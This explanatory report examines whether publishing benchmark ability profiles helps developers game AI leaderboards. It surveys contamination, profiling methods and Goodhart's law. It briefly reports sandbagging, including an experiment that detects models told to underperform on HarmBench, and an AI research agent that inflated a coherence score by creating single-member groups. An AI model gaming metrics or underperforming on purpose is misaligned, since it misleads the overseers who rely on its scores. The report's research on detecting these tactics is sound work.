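# Does publishing what AI benchmarks measure make them easier to game?

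## What is the worry about publishing what a benchmark measures?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and a model earns a point for each final number that matches the answer key. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and a model earns a point when its code passes a set of automatic checks. The ability or quality that a benchmark is meant to measure is called its construct, which is mathematical reasoning for GSM8K and programming for HumanEval. Any conclusion about the construct is an inference from the score, such as judging a model's mathematical reasoning from the fact that it solved 85% of the problems in GSM8K.

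Researchers can now check this inference by building an ability profile, which estimates how strongly a benchmark's scores depend on each of several abilities. A profile can show that a benchmark with "logic" in its name mostly rewards something else, which helps anyone interpreting the scores. The worry is that publishing profiles could also make benchmarks easier to game, by helping a developer who wants a high score more than a good model, or someone who wants to build a slanted test.

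### Leaderboards and the value of a high rank

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI laboratory uses the vote-based leaderboard run by Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Visitors have cast more than 82 million votes so far, by Arena's count.

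To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Every AI model gets a strength score, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two strength scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point on this scale means that A wins about 73% of the time. Software finds the scores that best fit the recorded votes and sorts the models by them. A model's place therefore depends on its competitors and on the prompts that visitors happen to type, whereas a model's score on GSM8K is the same whoever else takes the test.

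Benchmark results have influenced AI funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a speech-recognition benchmark that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 1987. AI systems failed to beat simpler statistical methods, and the result helped to bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's victory on the image benchmark ImageNet increased both. Today, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), rank on a vote-based leaderboard affects which model people choose and how much publicity, funding and revenue a company gets. Rankings can also influence which abilities developers invest in, according to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026). Measurement has itself become a business. Arena reached $100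 million in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell detailed evaluations to laboratories and other companies.

Developers spend money to score well on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 critical studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The paper adds that benchmarks now carry legal weight because the EU's AI Act relies on them in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

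The commercial value of a high rank is less certain than this suggests. Fleisig and colleagues state the commercial effects as background and do not measure them. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers and found that they deeply distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides, and mostly chose models on the advice of colleagues. This is a small sample of academics, and a company buying access for thousands of employees may behave quite differently. Still, the interviews are a reason not to assume that each place gained on a leaderboard brings in customers.

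### Gaming, contamination and benchmark-specific training

People often confuse three terms when discussing inflated scores. Benchmark gaming means raising a model's score or rank without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Benchmark-specific training is training intended to raise the score on a particular benchmark, whether or not it uses the test items.

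*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Nobody can tell from the scores which student is which. Telling the difference is even harder with AI models, because outsiders cannot inspect what a model saw in training. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that this contamination can be deliberate, but it can also happen because a developer indiscriminately collected web pages that contained test items.

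*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers tested four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt, and in one passage it reproduced a misspelling from the original. Over many such runs, it wrote out 96% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. This adjustment is deliberately harsh. The model might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, so some of the 16.6 points in doubt may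 be legitimate.

Benchmark-specific training is harder to detect. The same paper repeats an experiment with MaxxBench, a set of 89 familiar coding tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The model Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Such drops would be expected if developers had tuned their models to the familiar tasks, but also if the altered tasks were somewhat harder or the originals had leaked, so the drops alone are not enough to determine how the models got their scores.

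Not all benchmark-specific training is gaming. If a developer writes thousands of fresh arithmetic problems with GSM8K in mind and the model gets better at arithmetic, the higher score is deserved. Training is gaming when it raises the score without improving the ability. Some gaming involves no training. Fleisig and colleagues study dishonest voting, and Eriksson and colleagues note that a developer can try several prompt formats and report only the best result. Eriksson and colleagues also describe the reverse, "sandbagging", in which a developer makes a model do worse than it could, for instance to avoid safety regulation.

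An ability profile contains no test items, so publishing one cannot contaminate training data. The evidence on leaked tests therefore bears only indirectly on whether profiles are dangerous. If a profile helps a developer game a benchmark, it does so mainly by showing what to train for.

### The misuse statement

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) briefly raise the worry in *Benchmark Profiling*. They profiled ten widely used benchmarks by disabling small parts of a language model linked to particular abilities and recording how far its scores fell. They found that LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depends less on deduction than on common sense and understanding the order of events.

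In their ethics statement, Kim and colleagues write that a breakdown of benchmarks by ability might "in theory, help actors craft adversarial tests or game leaderboard metrics". They consider the risk low for two reasons. Reproducing their procedure takes "non-trivial compute", which limits how many people could misuse it. They also argue that transparency benefits the community in the end, because it exposes hidden shortcuts, which are ways for a model to score well without the ability that the benchmark's name suggests. This second argument would apply even if many people could misuse the method, since it weighs the benefits of openness against the harm. The evidence on training, real leaderboards and published flaws bears on both arguments only indirectly. No published study appears to have measured whether scores or rankings shift after somebody releases an ability profile.

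Kim and colleagues do not define "adversarial tests", and the phrase has at least two meanings that involve no misuse. Elsewhere they mention that the makers of WinoGrande, a benchmark about what pronouns refer to, "adversarially re-balanced" it, meaning they adjusted the items so that models could not pick the answer from superficial word patterns. Eriksson and colleagues use "adversarial testing" alongside "red teaming", in which people attack a model to find its failures before somebody else does. A third meaning fits a warning better, namely a test built to reach a verdict decided in advance. This report calls this adversarial test design, which means choosing, writing or weighting test items so that a chosen model comes out ahead or behind.

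### Four kinds of disclosure

"Publishing what a benchmark measures" can mean several things, which carry different risks. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the method for combining item scores into one number. The design is the construct, meaning what the test is intended to measure, and the evidence that the test measures it. Makers can disclose one without the other. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, makes both public, while Scale AI keeps the questions of its SEAL leaderboards secret and describes their design only in broad terms.

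The question of misuse requires a slightly finer division. The table lists four things that someone might disclose about a hypothetical benchmark of contract law.

| Disclosure | What it consists of | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions, with or without their answers | A two-page lease, followed by the question whether the tenant may leave in March |
| Design | The construct and the evidence that the test measures it | A document stating that the test covers the interpretation of contracts, with a study in which lawyers outscored students |
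| Ability profile | Estimates of how strongly scores depend on each of several abilities | Scores depend heavily on recalling details from the text, less on deduction, and hardly at all on reasoning about dates |
| Scoring flaws | Faults in the way answers earn credit | The checking program accepts any answer that mentions the right clause number |

Items are content in the sense of Truong and colleagues, and scoring flaws are facts about content. The ability profile is harder to classify. It belongs with the design because it is evidence about whether a test measures its construct, but it may contradict what the makers wrote there. In the example, the makers set out to test the interpretation of contracts, but the profile shows that careful copying from the text contributes a lot to a good score. A developer who reads only the design document learns what the makers hoped to reward. The profile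 adds an estimate of what the test does reward, and if profiles are dangerous at all, it is because these can differ.

The makers of a benchmark also decide whether to release its items and how much to say about its design. But once the items are public, any outside researcher with a suitable model can estimate a profile or look for flaws in the scoring, and publish the findings without asking the makers.

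### Three parties who might misuse it

Model developers are the most obvious concern. Suppose a company's model scores 71% on the contract-law benchmark. The company reads the published profile, sees how much of the score depends on recalling details, and trains the model on thousands of new passages with recall questions, none of them taken from the benchmark. The score rises to 79%, but lawyers who try the new version find that it interprets contracts no better than the old one. This benchmark-specific training involved no contamination, but it still counts as gaming because the lawyers noticed no improvement.

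A test-maker who favours one model can also game a benchmark. Truong and colleagues warn that a private company that both runs a benchmark and sells access or advice to the firms it ranks may subtly shape the benchmark in favour of paying clients or affiliated models. In an invented example, model A scores 90 on items that rely on recall and 60 on items that rely on deduction, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 72.5. If the test-maker gives deduction three quarters of the weight, B wins by 73.75 to 67.5. Every item is sound, and the weighting is easy to defend, since deduction surely matters in law. Vote-based leaderboards are open to similar manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues show that people can raise a model's rank by choosing prompts at which it excels.

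The remaining party is an outsider who doesn't care about the ranking but wants to find a model's weak points. Suppose a letting agency checks its contracts with the model that came top of the contract-law benchmark. A fraudster reads in the benchmark's profile that scores hardly depend on reasoning about dates, and guesses that nobody has checked how well the model handles them. He sends the agency leases in which the notice period contradicts the end date, and some get through. A security researcher could use the same profile to write the same leases and report the weakness to the agency.

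## How do researchers find out which abilities a benchmark draws on?

Researchers have three main ways to estimate a benchmark's ability profile. They can damage a model and see which scores fall, look for patterns in the scores of many models, or rate what each question requires. These methods need different kinds of access and can produce different profiles of the same benchmark. Both points matter for gaming because a developer can only exploit a profile that is available and roughly right.

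### Disabling parts of a model

Benchmark Profiling, the method behind the misuse statement by Kim and colleagues, works by damaging a model. It starts from a list of ten abilities adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The other three are recalling details from a supplied text ("contextual recall"), recalling facts learned in training ("long-term knowledge") and understanding how people or things in a passage are related ("semantic relationships"). For each ability, Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 2,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. A contextual recall question might include a passage stating that the Tiber flows through Rome, then ask which river is associated with Rome in the passage.

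The next step is to find the parts of the model that matter for each ability. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Kim and colleagues give each weight an importance score:

importance = | (∂L/∂θ) × θ |

Here θ is the value of the weight and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the questions for one ability. ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying this rate by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a rate of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.01 with a rate of 2 scores only 0.02. The researchers get these rates by training a copy of the model on the 2,000 questions, and then throw the copy away.

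They then set the top 1.024% of the original model's MLP weights to zero. MLP layers process each word's internal representation separately, whereas attention layers carry information between words. The researchers tried percentages from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose the smallest that clearly affected the intended ability. They left the attention layers alone because zeroing weights there broke the model. When they selected the 1.024% from all the weights, including those in attention layers, accuracy on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, fell from 77% to about 10%, and the model's answers became repeated numbers.

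Damaging only the MLP weights has subtler effects. In one GSM8K problem, a woman walks for five minutes in each of her eight working hours, and the model must work out how long she has walked after five days. The undamaged model correctly answers 200 minutes, while a damaged copy writes an equally fluent solution but answers 12,000.

Repeating the procedure for every ability gives ten damaged copies. Kim and colleagues run the original and all the copies on ten benchmarks and calculate an Ability Impact Score for each pairing of ability and benchmark:

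Ability Impact Score = (baseline − ablated) / (baseline − chance)

"Baseline" is the original model's accuracy, "ablated" is the damaged copy's accuracy, and "chance" is the accuracy expected from guessing. Chance is 0.25 on a test with four options and 0 on a test where the model must write its own answer. A score of 1 means the damage lowered accuracy to chance, and 0 means it made no difference. A negative score means accuracy improved.

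The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. Disabling contextual recall lowers its accuracy on GSM8K from 0.773 to 0.7354, so the score is

(0.773 − 0.7354) / (0.773 − 0) ≈ 0.05

On NQ-Open, a test of short factual questions, the same damage lowers accuracy from 0.1789 to 0.1202:

(0.1789 − 0.1202) / (0.1789 − 0) ≈ 0.33

The model's accuracy fell by fairly similar amounts on the two benchmarks, 3.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 5.9 on NQ-Open. The impact scores differ by a factor of nearly seven because its accuracy on NQ-Open was so low to begin with.

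The paper's full table of impact scores gives different values for these two cases, 0.072 and 0.088. The two sets cannot both follow from the formula, and which set is correct matters because in the full table the two benchmarks depend on contextual recall almost equally. The findings below rest on the full table, so their exact values are somewhat uncertain.

### What the profiles showed

Kim and colleagues report that every benchmark draws on several abilities, and the one its name suggests is often not the main one. GSM8K depended most on long-term knowledge (0.091) and semantic relationships (0.087). Quantitative reasoning scored 0.060, level with spatial reasoning and behind five other abilities. On LogiQA, the logical reasoning benchmark, temporal and commonsense reasoning each scored 0.033, while deduction scored 0.019.

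But the LogiQA scores are all small. Since LogiQA has four options, even a model with perfect accuracy would lose only about 2.5 percentage points from an impact of 0.033 (temporal reasoning) and about 1.4 from an impact of 0.019 (deduction). The claim that LogiQA depends more on temporal reasoning than on deduction therefore rests on a difference of at most about one point of accuracy.

The second finding is that benchmarks with similar labels can reward different abilities. CommonsenseQA depended most on inductive reasoning, while NQ-Open depended most on spatial and temporal reasoning, followed by contextual recall and long-term knowledge, even though people often treat both as tests of knowledge. Llama answered 77.1% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly and 17.9% of the NQ-Open questions. Some of that gap must come from the format, since only CommonsenseQA gives answer options, five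 per question. The role of contextual recall is puzzling, because NQ-Open questions come without a passage to recall anything from. The weights that Kim and colleagues labelled "contextual recall" probably have other functions as well.

Third, the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP had the largest impact scores and depended on a wide range of abilities. HumanEval was especially sensitive to the loss of semantic relationships (0.33). Kim and colleagues conclude that broad improvement raises scores on programming tests and that narrow training brings only modest gains, which would make these tests hard to game by training one ability. But the experiment only removed abilities and did not measure the gain from training a model on any of them. A simpler explanation for the wide range is that one wrong character can make a program fail, so almost any damage to a model will lower its score.

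The last finding is that an ability can lower a model's accuracy. According to the paper's text, Llama's accuracy on LogiQA rose by one or two points when the researchers disabled long-term knowledge, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the model to answers that are plausible but do not follow from the premises. The impact scores imply a much smaller effect. The most negative LogiQA score is −0.0098, which corresponds to a gain of at most 0.7 points, and the negative scores on WinoGrande correspond to gains of less than a tenth of a point. Gains that small could come from chance changes in the answers to a few questions.

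### Does the profile describe the benchmark or the model?

Each Ability Impact Score is specific to one benchmark and one model. If the profile of GSM8K mostly reflects how Llama in particular solves word problems, it will be of little use to a company training a different model.

To check this, Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models of about the same size. They rescaled each profile so that its lowest ability was 0 and its highest was 1, then compared the profiles on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. Because every value was above 0.5, they describe the profiles as broadly consistent.

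A mean of 0.64 is poor evidence that the three models share a profile. By the formula printed in the paper, two lists of ten random numbers, stretched in the same way, would typically score above 0.7. All three models also have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so even perfect agreement between them would not show whether much larger models solve these benchmarks in the same way.

The study also has no control for general damage, since Kim and colleagues did not zero an equal number of randomly chosen weights, or weights that matter for language in general. All ten sets of diagnostic questions use the same four-option format, so some of the weights identified with them may only help a model read a question and pick an option. Zeroing those weights would lower scores on almost any benchmark, whatever abilities it requires.

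The diagnostic questions have had a better test, though a limited one. Ten volunteers each looked at 50 questions and picked the ability that each question required. They chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across abilities. The paper calls them domain specialists, but they were postgraduates and early-career researchers aged 21 to 29. Their agreement shows that the questions appear to test the right abilities, but not that the questions are sound. For semantic relationships, one of the two abilities on which GSM8K supposedly depends most, Kim and colleagues gave o4-mini an example question to imitate. It states that Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, and asks who Alice is to Charlie. The answer key gives "His grandmother", but the correct option was "Not related".

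Benchmark Profiling requires the benchmark's items and the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. A developer could profile its own model on any public benchmark, and the result would be more relevant to it than a published profile of Llama. Either profile would show only which abilities the model would score lower without, and strengthening one of them might not raise the score.

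### Looking for patterns in many models' scores

Other researchers infer abilities without opening a model at all. Suppose that models with high scores in algebra nearly always have high scores in geometry too, while their French scores vary independently. The natural guess is that algebra and geometry share an underlying ability that French does not require. Factor analysis turns this guess into a calculation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) traces the method to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work of 1904 and applies it to AI by treating each task as a test question and each model as a test-taker. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

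score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the hidden ability, which models have in different amounts. The loading shows how strongly a benchmark depends on that ability. The remainder is measurement error plus anything specific to the benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. Software searches for the factors and loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the observed scores. When all scores are on a common scale, the square of a loading is the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means the factor accounts for 81%.

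In AI, the result is often one very large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used another collection of results, in which one factor explained almost 70% of the variation and at most three factors were larger than random data would produce.

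In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) finds that the large factor appears to reflect the number of weights in a model rather than general intelligence. He analysed the public Open LLM Leaderboard scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so any method that uses only correlations will find size first. When Kearns instead used a statistical model that let each ability depend explicitly on model size, the large factor disappeared and the scores were fitted better.

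A profile with one large factor is of very little use to someone trying to game the benchmarks. If scores on nine benchmarks all depend on general capability, the way to raise them is to build a more capable model, which is expensive and is not gaming. The smaller factors may be more useful because they show where benchmarks draw on different abilities, but they are harder to estimate and name.

### Item response theory

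Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. Item response theory, which educational testers developed, starts from the answers to individual items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the common two-parameter version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability (no longer a weight), b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 1 answers it correctly 88% of the time, and a model with ability −1 does so 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is better. The software estimates the abilities, difficulties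 and discriminations together from a large table of right and wrong answers.

An even simpler version omits discrimination and gives each model one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses this version to test the hypothesis that a single planning ability governs all the tasks in the planning benchmark ACPBench-Hard. The study found evidence for two distinct abilities instead.

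Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied safety benchmarks, where the "correct" answer is usually the safe one. They gave 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to up to 192 models, including closed models such as GPT and Claude, through an online interface. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on those estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

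The first factor shows how a profile could help a developer game a leaderboard. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. So models that do well on HarmBench tend to refuse too much. A developer that read this could make its model refuse more readily and expect a higher HarmBench score, even if the model got no better at judging what is harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not try this, and a developer might well have guessed it from the benchmark's name. Leaderboard operators could use the same finding to counter this strategy, by reporting a measure of excessive refusal beside HarmBench.

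Item statistics can also help catch misconduct. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unusual pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be excessively cautious on some HarmBench items, a mild form of sandbagging, and then looked for such patterns. They caught at least 80% of these selective cases, with a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. Publishing item statistics helps auditors, because they need only those statistics and the model's answers to run this check. The tests covered sandbagging from simple instructions, and a model trained to hide its weaknesses might produce a more natural pattern of mistakes.

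A further extension, multidimensional item response theory, lets each item depend on several abilities at once. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies it to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The software found two main dimensions without using any information about what each benchmark was for, and the researchers identified them as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched their labels, but BBQ did not. BBQ is supposed to test whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and developers commonly report it as a safety benchmark. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A model may therefore do badly on BBQ because it confuses the people in a story, and a developer could raise its BBQ score by improving its reasoning without making it less prejudiced.

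BenchMIRT also shows differences within a benchmark. Most of HarmBench is closely related to safety, but its questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, are much less so. Ai2 warns that this level of detail could be misused, because someone could use the estimates to identify the most informative safety questions and remove them, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. Ai2 notes that existing tools already make this possible, and considers the transparency worth the risk. This warning is more specific than the one from Kim and colleagues, and it concerns whoever assembles the test, since a developer facing a fixed public benchmark cannot remove its questions.

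In both factor analysis and item response theory, it is hard to tell what the factors mean. According to *SkillEval* (2026), multidimensional models are hard to interpret and "non-identifiable", meaning that different sets of abilities can fit the same answers equally well. Suppose the data support two dimensions, which a researcher calls reasoning and knowledge. Two other dimensions, reasoning plus knowledge and reasoning minus knowledge, would predict exactly the same answers, so the researcher needs another rule to choose between the pairs. *SkillEval* addresses this by estimating skills that people can understand, and its results are stable from one run to the next. Ai2 likewise recovered the same two dimensions each time it repeated its analysis.

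Results that are stable across runs can still change when the models or benchmarks change. In a preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that the factors researchers found in language models changed within a few months as new models appeared. Ai2 acknowledges that its models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different selection of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. A developer building a new frontier model would be relying on patterns among models it hopes to surpass.

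### Rating what each question demands

The third approach examines the questions themselves, which avoids this dependence on a particular group of models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Its 18 scoring guides each describe how much a task demands of one ability or area of knowledge, from 0 for none to 5 or more. A further scale records how hard it is to guess the answer. In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

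The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the guides to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Adding up the ratings for a benchmark's items gives its demand profile.

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether each benchmark measures what its makers claim. They call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items have an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, which ensures a spread of easy and hard items. They call it specific if its average demand is below 2 on every scale it does not claim to measure. No benchmark in the set had both high sensitivity and high specificity. The Civil Service Examination benchmark claims to test logical reasoning, but by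 these criteria it was sensitive only to knowledge of the applied and social sciences. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, was sensitive only to attention and scanning, the ability to find the relevant details in a long patient record.

The exact verdicts depend on the cut-offs. MedCalcBench's average demand for attention, for example, was 2.0, exactly at the cut-off. The verdicts also depend on which abilities each method includes, because neither method can find an ability that isn't on its list. ADeLe has no scale for temporal reasoning, so a benchmark about the order of events, such as TimeQA, has to count as a test of quantitative and logical reasoning, and then appears not to measure what it is meant to measure. Kim and colleagues include temporal reasoning among their ten abilities, but have no equivalent of ADeLe's attention scale.

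ADeLe places models on the same scales as questions. A model's ability is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model scores 90.5% on that benchmark. It scores 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems whose demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. The comparison also explains why the model does slightly worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on the easy version of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning, but it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

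Predicting results on new material is a stronger test of whether the ratings capture anything real. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer an item correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. On familiar benchmarks, the program's AUROC averaged 0.84 across 15 models, level with the better of two alternatives that used the text of the questions. On benchmarks the program had never seen, its average fell to 0.75, but both alternatives fell much further. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The nearest number in the research is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar benchmarks, so 0.75 is a better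 guide to how well the ratings carry over to new tests.

The ratings describe what a question appears to require from someone who solves it properly, so they can miss shortcuts that would let a model game the benchmark. If the correct option is usually the longest, a model could learn to pick the longest option without having any of the abilities in the profile. The guessing scale accounts for obvious cues and the number of options, but a rater who reads one item at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that runs through thousands. Disabling parts of a model might reveal such a shortcut, because it tests how the model gets its answers.

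### What a developer could act on

The methods differ in who can carry them out and in how directly a developer could use the results.

| Method | Access needed | What a developer could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling parts of a model | The model's weights and the benchmark's items | Abilities that its own model relies on |
| Factor analysis | Scores of many models on many benchmarks | Groups of benchmarks that rise or fall together |
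| Item response theory | Many models' answers to individual items | Items that best separate strong models from weak ones |
| Demand ratings | The items and a capable model to rate them | Named abilities, with the level that the items require |

Demand ratings give developers the clearest guide to what to train. If a developer knows that a benchmark requires level 4 in scientific knowledge and that its model reaches level 3, it has an obvious target. The ratings also show where training would help little. Zhou and colleagues argue that if the DeepSeek model's quantitative ability dropped from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, because the typical item requires only level 2. By the same reasoning, raising that ability above 4.5 would not improve the score much.

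This may also explain why the methods seem to give different results for GSM8K. In the demand ratings, a typical item requires some quantitative reasoning, a little logic and not much else. In the Llama profile, the benchmark depends more on factual knowledge and semantic relationships than on quantitative reasoning. Both could be true if Llama can lose some of its skill with numbers and still do well, but struggles to keep track of who owns what in a word problem. The difference could also come from the flaws in the diagnostic questions and the lack of a control, and no research published so far shows which explanation is right. A developer who wanted a higher GSM8K score would have to choose between training on facts and relationships, based on the Llama profile, and training on arithmetic, based on the benchmark's name.

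## What does theory say about optimising a score and revealing how it is made up?

Suppose the developer did know which abilities would raise its GSM8K score. Economists and computer scientists have studied similar situations for decades, usually with students, employees or loan applicants in the developer's place. They use mathematical models to work out how people who want a good result behave when the rule for judging them is public and when it is secret. The answers vary, mostly because some models assume that effort to raise a score is wasted, while others allow it to improve whatever the score is meant to measure.

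### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control events. People now use the name Goodhart's law for a broader claim, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. Knowing how a test is made up matters more for some of them than for others.

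Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. In the simplest case,

score = ability + noise

so a model with an unusually high score probably has both high ability and good luck. Suppose both parts follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 points for ability and 4 for noise. Ability then accounts for 64/(64 + 16), or 80%, of the variation in scores, and a model that scores 10 points above the mean is on average only 8 points better than the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any imperfect measure. It is also the easiest to correct for, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can adjust for it. Publishing an ability profile does not make the noise any larger.

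Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, an arithmetic benchmark might have 1,000 problems, 30 of which have a wrong answer in the key. Among models that score between 40% and 90%, a higher score nearly always means better arithmetic. But a model that never made a mistake would score 97%, so any model above that must have matched some of the wrong answers. A published list of the faulty items would help a developer score above 97%. An ability profile would help much less, because it contains no information about individual items.

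Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic judge trained on human ratings may learn to reward length. A model optimised for that judge's scores will then write longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which changes the relationship between students' scores on two tests. A developer might do something similar by drilling a model on the multiple-choice format. A profile makes this failure more likely, because a developer can only target a component of the score if it knows or guesses that it is there. The developer can also make this mistake unintentionally, because some of the abilities that factor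 analysis picks out may accompany high scores without causing them, and training those would waste money.

Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody whose goals differ from the evaluator's and who knows what the evaluator will measure. ("Adversarial" describes the developer here, whereas adversarial test design is something a test-maker does.) In the standard illustration, a story from colonial India that may be a legend, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The developer in the contract-law example behaves in much the same way when it drills its model on recall to climb the leaderboard. Because adversarial Goodhart requires knowledge of the measure, a published profile could do the most harm here.

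But an optimiser can sometimes find a measure's weak points by trial and error. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent assigned to improve a system that sorts material into nested groups. One measure of success was how coherent the groups were. The agent found that it could raise this score by allowing more and smaller groups, until the deepest levels consisted of single-member groups. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in more than 150 attempts across 15 runs, the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once. They concluded that the criteria conflicted with each other.

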